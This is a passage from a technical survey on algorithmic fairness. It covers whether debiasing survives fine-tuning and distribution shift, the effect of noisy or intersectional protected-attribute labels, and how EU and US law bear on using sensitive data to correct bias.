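The bias score also fell when the first stage had no debiasing, so most of the improvement over training on the final task alone came from the extra hate speech data. Debiasing lowered the score by a further 1.8 and 1.4 points, less than the variation between runs. The results were more favourable in a second test, on harmless newspaper sentences that mention the groups, where debiasing in the first stage raised accuracy from 67% to 75% for the Gab classifier and from 77% to 81% for the Stormfront one. The effect was also clearer when the two stages used different halves of the Gab data, with debiasing lowering the bias score from 17.7 to 10.0.

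Debiasing the final task directly worked much better for hate speech, but not for dialect. In the dialect task, models had to detect abusive tweets without wrongly flagging African American English. On a collection of tweets in that dialect, all assumed to be harmless, adversarial training on the final task lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 77.5%. Adversarial training in the first stage raised it to 81.2%, compared with 79.0% for a first stage without an adversary.

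In another experiment, a model learned first to predict professions from biographies and then to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Adversarial training in the first stage reduced the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 10.5 to 9.3 points. But the gap was only 8.0 points when the model skipped the first stage, so the transfer itself had increased the bias. Attempts to reduce several biases at once were also unreliable, and one combination of datasets produced more bias on the Gab posts than ordinary transfer did.

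Freezing the encoder in the second stage did not reliably make the benefit last longer. It lowered the score on Gab to 7.8 but raised the score on Stormfront to 8.2, and accuracy on the dialect tweets fell from 81% to 65%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder is less flexible, which makes the new classifier more likely to rely on simple but misleading clues. Freezing the encoder can keep A out of Z only if A has already been removed, and neither method had been shown to remove it fully.

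### Debiasing before any task is known

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, got a more discouraging result by changing RoBERTa before fine-tuning it as usual. They used a linear method to remove a bias subspace from its word vectors, at many strengths. In other experiments, they added random noise to the word vectors or started from a network with no pre-training. The tasks were to predict professions from the online biographies, with pronouns deleted, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia.

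The linear method reduced the model's tendency to associate professions with "he" or "she", but it hardly affected the fine-tuned classifier. At every debiasing strength, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon's biography as a female surgeon's. Across professions, the gender gaps after very strong debiasing correlated at 0.96 with the gaps after none. Even the network without pre-training had a similar pattern of gaps (correlation 0.93). On toxic comments, that correlation was only 0.64. The typical bias there fell slightly, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not.

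This suggests that the classifiers learned most of their bias from the fine-tuning data. In a regression across all the experiments, a 10% increase in the share of women's biographies in a profession was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. The bias measured before fine-tuning had a much smaller effect. But a regression doesn't prove cause and effect, and balancing the number of women's and men's biographies within each profession in the fine-tuning data barely changed the gaps. Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term reduced bias only in the network without pre-training. The pre-trained model had already learned how people use such words, so its original training also affected its bias.

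Jin and colleagues debiased a classifier while it was learning a first task, and the second task often involved the same mistake, such as treating "Muslim" as a sign of hate. Steed and colleagues instead debiased general word associations before fine-tuning, and these may have little to do with how a classifier recognises surgeons. They consider the results compatible, since both show that fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Fine-tuning on a debiased first task can therefore reduce a bias from pre-training, though a biased final task can bring one back.

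*Bias after Prompting* (2025) finds that biases from pre-training can carry over when a model is adapted by prompting, which uses written instructions instead of further training. This is to be expected, since prompting doesn't change the model's weights and there is no biased final task to dominate the result. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that earlier work found stronger links between a model's internal bias and its later behaviour under prompting than under fine-tuning.

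*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) computes a change to the weights that reduces bias in a base model, then applies the same change to versions of Llama and Mistral already trained to follow instructions. This reduced bias in those models too, with only minor harm to language ability. The paper concludes that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will themselves be essentially unbiased, but the experiment doesn't test this. The change was applied after instruction training, so the results don't show whether such training would undo it.

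*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) debiases BERT and GPT-2 before fine-tuning them on several tasks. It finds that its new method leaves no more bias than standard counterfactual data augmentation, but the comparison doesn't show how much of either method's effect survives fine-tuning.

### New populations

The parity bound holds for any label, but only for the population in which Z is invariant. Suppose an encoder outputs one bit, Z, indicating whether a loan applicant has a steady job. In the national training data, half of each group does, so Z has marginal invariance. The bank then opens a branch in a town where a factory that employed mostly people from the first group has closed. There, 30% of applicants in the first group and 50% in the second have steady jobs. A classifier that approves applicants with steady jobs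 has a demographic parity gap of 0.2 in this town, although neither it nor the encoder has changed.

Lechner and colleagues prove that parity can fail completely in some population. They also argue that populations do vary in practice, since loan applicants differ between branches and from year to year. One of their examples is misleading. The training data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a branch has 80 and 37 applicants. A change in group sizes doesn't by itself widen the parity gap, because demographic parity compares rates within each group. The gap grows only if the mix of people within a group changes, as in the factory town.

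Creager, one of LAFTR's developers, accepts in his thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), that such representations are vulnerable to the worst possible shift. But he argues that the worst case, such as a complete reversal of which group is privileged, may be unrealistic, and he recommends working out which shifts are likely before using a representation. That is sensible advice, but the factory closure shows that even an ordinary local change can produce a substantial gap.

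Suppose the share of members whose Z falls in any given set changes by at most ε₀ in the first group and ε₁ in the second. The parity gap of any classifier can then grow by at most ε₀ + ε₁. For example, a bound of 0.12 on the gap becomes 0.22 if each group's distribution shifts by up to 0.05. An organisation can check parity at a new site by training new attackers there. This requires values of A but not of Y, whereas checking equalized odds requires both.

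Tests on real data show that fairness often fails to carry over to new data. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, trained networks to classify the gender of faces, with race as A, and tested them on a different collection of photographs. LAFTR reduced the equalized odds gap on the original collection from 4.8 to 2.4 percentage points, but the gap on the new collection was 9.8 points, almost the same as the 9.9 for ordinary training. A model that predicted income fairly in California was unfair in other states.

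An and colleagues explain this by treating the data as a mixture of groups whose proportions can change. Suppose a medical model has equal error rates for men and women on images from an old scanner, but a gap of 20 points on images from a new one. If the scanner a patient gets doesn't depend on sex or illness, the gap is 2 points at a hospital that takes 90% of its images with the old scanner and 18 points at one that takes 90% with the new scanner. If the first hospital has no new scanners at all, it can't detect the problem from its own data. In experiments with artificial images, LAFTR stayed fair when only the proportions changed, but not when the new data contained objects of a size absent from its training data.

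### Medical models at other hospitals

Schrouff and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in health care, where a model that was fair at one hospital was unfair at another. In a dermatology task, they also found that sites differed in more complicated ways than most proposed remedies assume. For example, a remedy for a change in the mix of patients may not work if the hospitals also differ in which conditions they see and how they take images.

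Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked which model a hospital should choose if other hospitals will use it too. They found that correcting a model's use of demographic information could make it fair on data like its training data, but often not on data from other sites. Models whose representations revealed less about patients' demographic attributes tended to be fairer at new sites, so choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap on the original data was not the best rule.

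Low leakage may therefore be useful when the population changes, because a classifier is less able to treat groups differently if its representation contains less information about them. This is a tendency across models, so the least leaky model may still be unfair at a particular hospital.

### When removing the attribute can improve performance

Whether removal helps or harms accuracy also depends on the difference between the training data and the data the model will meet. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, divide each input into features t that reflect the condition to be predicted and features g that reflect the protected attribute. For a skin lesion, t might be the lesion itself and g the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a population unbiased if g adds nothing to t as a predictor of the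 label:

P(Y | t, g) = P(Y | t).

This can fail if the condition looks different in the two groups, if it is more common in one of them, or if doctors label patients differently depending on their group. Jones and colleagues assume for their analysis that these differences are spurious, but note that some are medically genuine and that it takes an expert to tell which.

They then set two requirements for a method that makes Z independent of A. It is effective if ordinary training would have put information about A into Z and the method prevents this. It is harmless if Z still contains all the input's information about Y on the test data. Their main theorem is that no method can be both effective and harmless if the training and test data come from the same population.

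The proof assumes that an ordinary encoder keeps only what it needs to predict Y. Such an encoder includes g only if g helps predict Y in the training data, so there is something to remove only if those data are biased. Removing g is harmless only if g does not help predict Y in the test data, which requires those data to be unbiased. Both conditions can hold only if the training and test data come from different populations.

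Suppose that half of each group is ill and that t perfectly indicates who is ill. In the training data, doctors have recorded only 40% of the ill people in the second group as ill, and have recorded everyone else correctly. An ordinary model learns to classify everyone in the second group as healthy, because even the ill people in that group are mostly labelled healthy. A model without access to g predicts illness from t alone.

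| | Agreement with labels like those in training | Accuracy where labels are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 90% | 75% |
| Model that ignores g | 85% | 100% |

Removing the attribute appears to lower the score by five points if the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, but raises it by 25 points if the test labels are correct. Jones and colleagues use the theorem to explain why removing the attribute gave no consistent gain on several benchmarks, which drew training and test data from the same source.

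The assumption about ordinary encoders does not always hold for real networks. Elazar and Goldberg, and later Song and Shmatikov, found that encoders keep information about protected attributes even when it is irrelevant to the task. Removing this irrelevant information could be effective and harmless, even on data from the same population. It still wouldn't improve a model that already makes the best use of its input, so the practical conclusion mostly holds. Anyone who expects removal to improve accuracy should be able to say what is wrong with the training data and why the problem will be absent later. The theorem does not address removal meant to achieve demographic parity for its own sake or to hide A from a recipient.

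### Fair consistency regularisation

An and colleagues propose a method for adapting a model to a new population when the organisation has inputs and values of A for that population but no labels. It builds on self-training, which uses a model's own confident predictions as labels for further training. The method alters each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the model to give the altered picture the same label as the original. If the alterations resemble the differences between the two populations' pictures, correct labels can spread from familiar pictures to unfamiliar ones.

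Ordinary self-training can spread them better in one group than in another. An and colleagues therefore compute the consistency loss separately for each combination of A and predicted label, and minimise

Σ λ_{a,y} L_{a,y},

where L_{a,y} penalises changes of prediction in one combination and λ_{a,y} is inversely proportional to the number of confident predictions there. If the model is confident about 400 pictures in one combination and 100 in another, the second gets four times the weight. The full objective adds LAFTR's task and fairness losses on the original, labelled data.

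A theorem motivates the method. It considers a student model that learns from a fixed teacher and bounds the student's equalized odds gap over both populations by

[2 / (c − 1)] × (γ + μ + cR).

Here γ is the largest difference in the teacher's error rate between combinations, μ is how often the student may disagree with the teacher, and R is the share of pictures in the worst combination for which an alteration can change the student's prediction. The constant c, which must be above 3, measures how well the alterations connect the pictures within each combination. With c = 5, γ = 0.02, μ = 0.05 and R = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.085. The bound assumes a teacher that is already fairly accurate in the new population, and similarly accurate across combinations, but the organisation has no such model. In practice, the model from the previous round of training serves as the teacher and ideally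 improves over time, but the theorem does not cover this process.

The table shows the results on the new collection of faces. One row reports domain-adversarial training combined with CFair, the method from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*.

| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 74.4% | 9.8 |
| CFair with domain-adversarial training | 74.6% | 5.3 |
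| LAFTR with ordinary self-training | 83.9% | 9.3 |
| LAFTR with fair consistency | 85.5% | 5.7 |

Ordinary self-training made the model much more accurate but hardly any fairer. Balancing the consistency loss cut the gap by about two-fifths and slightly raised accuracy. CFair with domain-adversarial training had an equally small gap but was less accurate. The remaining gap is more than twice the 2.4 points that LAFTR achieved on the original collection.

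The balancing seems to matter, since the gap rose to 7.7 points when every combination had the same weight. The choice of alterations mainly affects accuracy. With only cropping and flipping, accuracy fell to 77.3%, but the gap was still smaller than with ordinary self-training under the same conditions (4.3 points versus 6.6).

Suitable alterations are harder to find for tables of personal records, which have no obvious equivalent of cropping a photograph. An and colleagues adapted the Californian income model to other states by randomly changing entries. Accuracy improved slightly, and unfairness fell in most of those states but not all. An organisation that adapts a model this way therefore still needs some labelled records from the new site to check whether it worked there.

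## Wrong, coarse and restricted attribute labels

The methods and tests described so far treat the recorded value of A as correct. But people misreport their religion or ethnicity for fear of discrimination, analysts guess race from an address, and forms offer too few categories. The harm from wrong labels depends mainly on whether the errors are related to the model's predictions.

### Random errors

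Suppose that two groups are the same size and that a model accepts 60% of the first and 35% of the second, a demographic parity gap of 0.25. A clerk records each person's group wrongly with a probability of 20%, whoever the person is. Of the people recorded in the first group, 80% belong there and 20% don't, so their acceptance rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 35%, or 55%. The rate for the recorded second group is 40%, and the measured gap is 0.15. If ε is the probability of an error,

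measured gap = (1 − 2ε) × true gap.

Apart from sampling error, random mistakes in the attribute labels can hide unfairness but can't create it, because a true gap of zero still measures as zero. Anyone who knows the error rate ε can estimate the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2ε.

The measured gap shrinks more when one group is small. If only 10% of people belong to the second group and the clerk still mislabels 20% of people, 31% of those recorded in that group actually belong to it. A true gap of 0.25 then appears as 0.07.

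Label errors also lower leakage scores. If two groups are equal in size and 20% of the recorded labels are wrong, an attacker that infers the true attribute correctly for 75% of people scores 65% against the recorded labels, and a perfect attacker scores only 80%.

Wrong labels do less harm to the removal itself. With enough data, LEACE learns exactly the same eraser from randomly flipped labels as from correct ones, because its formula uses only the direction of the difference between the group means, and random errors shrink this difference without changing its direction. An adversary trained on such labels also still has the right target, but its training signal is weaker.

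In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern prove that the adjustment of Hardt and colleagues, when fitted on faulty labels and applied with correct ones, can't widen the gap in true or false positive rates if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same Y and the same true A, the recorded label must be independent of the model's prediction. Second, within each outcome class, the two groups' shares of wrong labels must add up to no more than 100%, with neither at 100%. Faulty labels make the model look fairer than it is, so the method corrects it less than it would with correct labels.

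They tested this on drug-use records from 1,885 people, with gender guessed from two personality scores. The guesses were wrong 40% of the time. Even so, for a model that predicted amphetamine use, the adjustment cut the gap in true positive rates from 0.085 to 0.076 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.106 to 0.065. For cannabis, the false positive gap rose from 0.052 to 0.073, which they attributed to the small sample.

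### Errors related to the prediction

Label errors that depend on a person's features can make a gap appear where none exists. Suppose a lender guesses race from neighbourhood, and its model also favours applicants from wealthy neighbourhoods. Each of two groups has 1,000 applicants, and the model accepts 500 from each. The lender records 200 accepted members of the second group as belonging to the first, because they live in wealthy neighbourhoods where most residents belong to the first group. It also records 200 rejected members of the first group as belonging to the second. Each recorded group still has 1,000 members, but the first now has 700 accepted applicants and the second has 300. The measured gap is 0.4 although the true gap is zero, and only 20% of the labels are wrong, as before. The opposite pattern of errors would make a true gap of 0.4 appear to be zero.

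A theorem in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) implies that this is the worst case. If a model meets a fairness criterion on the recorded groups, it can miss that criterion on each true group by at most γ, the largest difference in any event's probability between the true group and its recorded version. When the errors leave the groups' sizes unchanged, γ is no larger than the share of the group's members with a wrong label. If 20% of each group's members are mislabelled, each group's acceptance rate can differ from the overall rate by up to 0.2, so the gap between the groups can reach 0.4.

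Correcting a model with wrong attribute labels can make it less fair. When Awasthi and colleagues gave wrong labels only to people whose outcome the model had mispredicted, the correction made the model for the Adult data far less fair, even at moderate error rates. They advise against using the method if the label errors may be related to the model's predictions.

Wang, Guo and colleagues propose two safer ways of training. One requires the criterion to hold for every possible group within a distance γ of the recorded one. It needs only an upper limit on the error rate, but it guards against many patterns of error that never occur. The other uses a small extra dataset with both true and recorded labels to estimate how often each recorded label stands for each true group. It then requires the criterion to hold for every split of the errors between accepted and rejected people that fits these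 frequencies.

On the Adult data with three racial groups, and on credit records, both methods met their criteria for the true groups on average, even when half the labels were wrong. Models trained on the faulty labels alone violated the criteria more as label errors increased. Both methods made more prediction errors than those models, especially the method based on distance. The researchers changed the labels uniformly at random, so the experiments don't test the kind of label error for which these methods are most needed.

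### Race inferred from place and wording

Elazar and Goldberg tested the removal of race on tweets from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor's *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). To label the tweets, Blodgett and colleagues looked up the racial make-up of the census area each tweet came from, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged it over each author's tweets. A statistical model then learned a vocabulary for each of four census categories and estimated the mix of categories in each tweet from the author's average and the tweet's words. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood could therefore count as something other than African American English if its wording was standard.

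Blodgett and colleagues wanted to find a dialect, and they validated the model for that purpose. Of 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to the dialect's pronunciation, 30 were more typical of the African American vocabulary. This is good evidence about dialect but weak evidence about any writer's race. They warn that not all African Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African American. The "Asian" vocabulary contained mainly foreign words.

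Elazar and Goldberg kept only the labels with a confidence above 80%. This filter probably tied the labels more closely to dialect, because it tends to drop authors whose wording doesn't match their neighbourhood. A classifier trained directly on the tweets predicted race with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age. Race may have been easier to predict partly because the words had helped to determine the race labels.

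Removing this label from Z therefore mostly removes dialect. A Black author who writes standard English may still be identifiable as Black from topics or place names, and no test against these labels would reveal it. The labelling errors also depend on wording, which is also the sentiment model's input, so the reassuring results for random errors don't apply. However, if the concern is that a model misclassifies dialect as abuse, dialect is the right label, and researchers should describe their results as being about dialect.

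### Combinations of attributes

Removing race and gender separately doesn't necessarily remove their combination. Suppose race and gender are independent coin flips, and let Z be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 for white women and Black men and 0 for white men and Black women. Half of each racial group and half of each gender has Z = 1, so Z is independent of each attribute, and an adversary that predicts either one from Z does no better than chance. But a model that accepts people with Z = 1 accepts every white woman and no Black woman.

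An adversary that predicts all four combinations would detect this, because Z would raise its accuracy from 25% to 50%. LEACE would leave this Z unchanged if fitted to the two attributes, but would erase it if fitted to the four combinations. Wrong labels make combinations harder to check. If each attribute's label is wrong for a random 20% of people, both labels are right for only 64%. A true gap of 0.25 between people with Z = 1 and people with Z = 0 then appears as 0.09 when measured with these labels.

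Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, tested whether it helps to target combinations of attributes. One task was to detect hate speech in tweets. The researchers had four binary attributes for each tweet's author: gender, age, race and whether the author lived in the US. These define 8 single groups, such as women, and 16 full combinations. Including partial combinations, such as older women, there are 80 groups.

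They compared INLP with a model trained under constraints on how far each group's true positive rate may differ from the overall rate. With 80 groups, ordinary INLP would remove 80 dimensions in every round, so they removed only the main direction shared by each round's classifiers. For each version, they used validation data to choose the fairest model that lost at most 10% of predictive performance. The table shows how far true positive rates differ from the overall rate across all 80 groups in the test data.

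| Method | Groups targeted | F1 | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| INLP | Single | 0.732 | 0.076 | 0.242 |
| INLP | Full combinations | 0.736 | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| INLP | All 80 | 0.737 | 0.054 | 0.199 |
| Constraints | Single | 0.724 | 0.031 | 0.274 |
| Constraints | Full combinations | 0.746 | 0.043 | 0.172 |
| Constraints | All 80 | 0.715 | 0.047 | 0.150 |

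Constraints on single groups gave the smallest average difference but left one group 0.274 away from the overall rate. Constraints on all 80 groups nearly halved that figure and raised the average. (The paper's text credits this version with the lowest average too, which its own figures contradict.)

Another task was to tell nurses from surgeons in online biographies, with gender and the wealth of the person's country as the attributes. Here, constraints on single attributes did best on both measures. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that targeting combinations helps INLP but adds little to constrained training. The largest difference is also a noisy measure because some combinations are tiny. Only 2.5% of the nurses, for example, came from poorer countries. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) calls the study by Subramanian and colleagues the earliest work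 on removing intersectional biases from language models and found relatively few others.

### Records that nobody can match to people

Sometimes an organisation has attribute records but can't tell whose they are, for instance when they come from an anonymous survey. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, try to erase A in this situation. Their algorithm, AMSAL, starts by assigning the records to people at random. It finds the directions in Z that covary most with the assigned attribute, then reassigns the records to fit those directions better while keeping each group close to its known size. It repeats both steps many times, then removes the final directions from Z. The method assumes that the correct assignment should produce a stronger covariance than a random one. The final assignments can also serve as labels for INLP.

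This works when A is the most prominent division in the data. On the online biographies, encoded with BERT, AMSAL assigned the right gender to 85% of people. Using these assignments, INLP cut the typical gap in true positive rates from 0.20 to 0.09, compared with 0.08 using true labels, and lowered accuracy from 79% to 67%. With a simpler encoder, AMSAL assigned the right gender to only about 55% of people. INLP then left the gap at about 0.2, although it cut the gap to 0.09 with true labels.

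On the dialect tweets, AMSAL removed information about sentiment instead of race. Half the tweets were positive and half came from each racial group, so the group sizes could not be used to distinguish race from sentiment. AMSAL's assignments agreed with race for 55% to 59% of the tweets and with sentiment for 74% to 76%. Erasure lowered the accuracy of sentiment predictions from 77% to 52%, which is close to guessing, and widened the gap between the groups from 0.14 to 0.17.

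Shao and colleagues report that the problem is much smaller when 80% of the tweets are positive, because the sizes then differ. AMSAL still lowered the F1 score in that test from 0.66 to 0.49. Giving every tweet the same label would score 0.44. They recommend checking whether the assignments match Y before using the result. An owner can use this check to predict damage to task performance, but not to confirm that the assignments match A.

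### European law on sensitive data

Guessing each person's attribute, as AMSAL does, may itself count as processing sensitive data, so it may not avoid the legal restrictions on collecting labels. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include race or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). Sex and age are not on the list, so only the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

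Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and added Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

Article 4a keeps the permission and sets six conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must limit re-use of the data and protect them with measures such as pseudonymisation. It must control and document access to the data and keep them from other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why the processing was strictly necessary.

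The new article also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits. The extension doesn't require anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems can already use the permission to prepare for their own duties on bias, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028.

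These conditions seem to favour methods that need A only during fitting, such as adversarial training, reweighing and LEACE, because the owner can delete the labels afterwards. Separate thresholds need A for every new person, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete it. The ban on passing the data to other parties makes it harder for outsiders to test for leakage. An organisation that has deleted its labels must collect new ones before checking a model on a new population.

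The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that the proposal made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. It considers this especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. But it also wants organisations to find and correct bias, which is hard without such data. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 that the processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text requires strict necessity.

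### American law on different treatment

Article 4a deals with data protection. It doesn't settle whether a correction based on A is itself discrimination, which is the harder question in the United States. Title VII bans using different cut-off scores for employment tests, adjusting their scores, or otherwise altering their results on the basis of race or sex. This ban clearly covers group-specific thresholds for a hiring test, but it is less clear whether it covers a method that uses A only in training and produces one model for everyone.

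The closest guidance from the Supreme Court is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which concerned promotion exams for firefighters. The city of New Haven had discarded the results because white candidates had far outscored Black candidates. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer may take such a step only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But it also accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

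A developer could argue that reweighing or adversarial training is part of designing the test. A rejected applicant could answer that the finished model still treats people differently by inferred group, as Lohaus and colleagues argue some parity-trained networks do. *Ricci* doesn't settle this, since it involved a written exam, not a trained model.

In April 2025, a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order weakens one incentive to correct a model but doesn't remove the risk of a disparate-treatment claim. Using the labels only to measure gaps carries less of that risk because it changes nobody's result.
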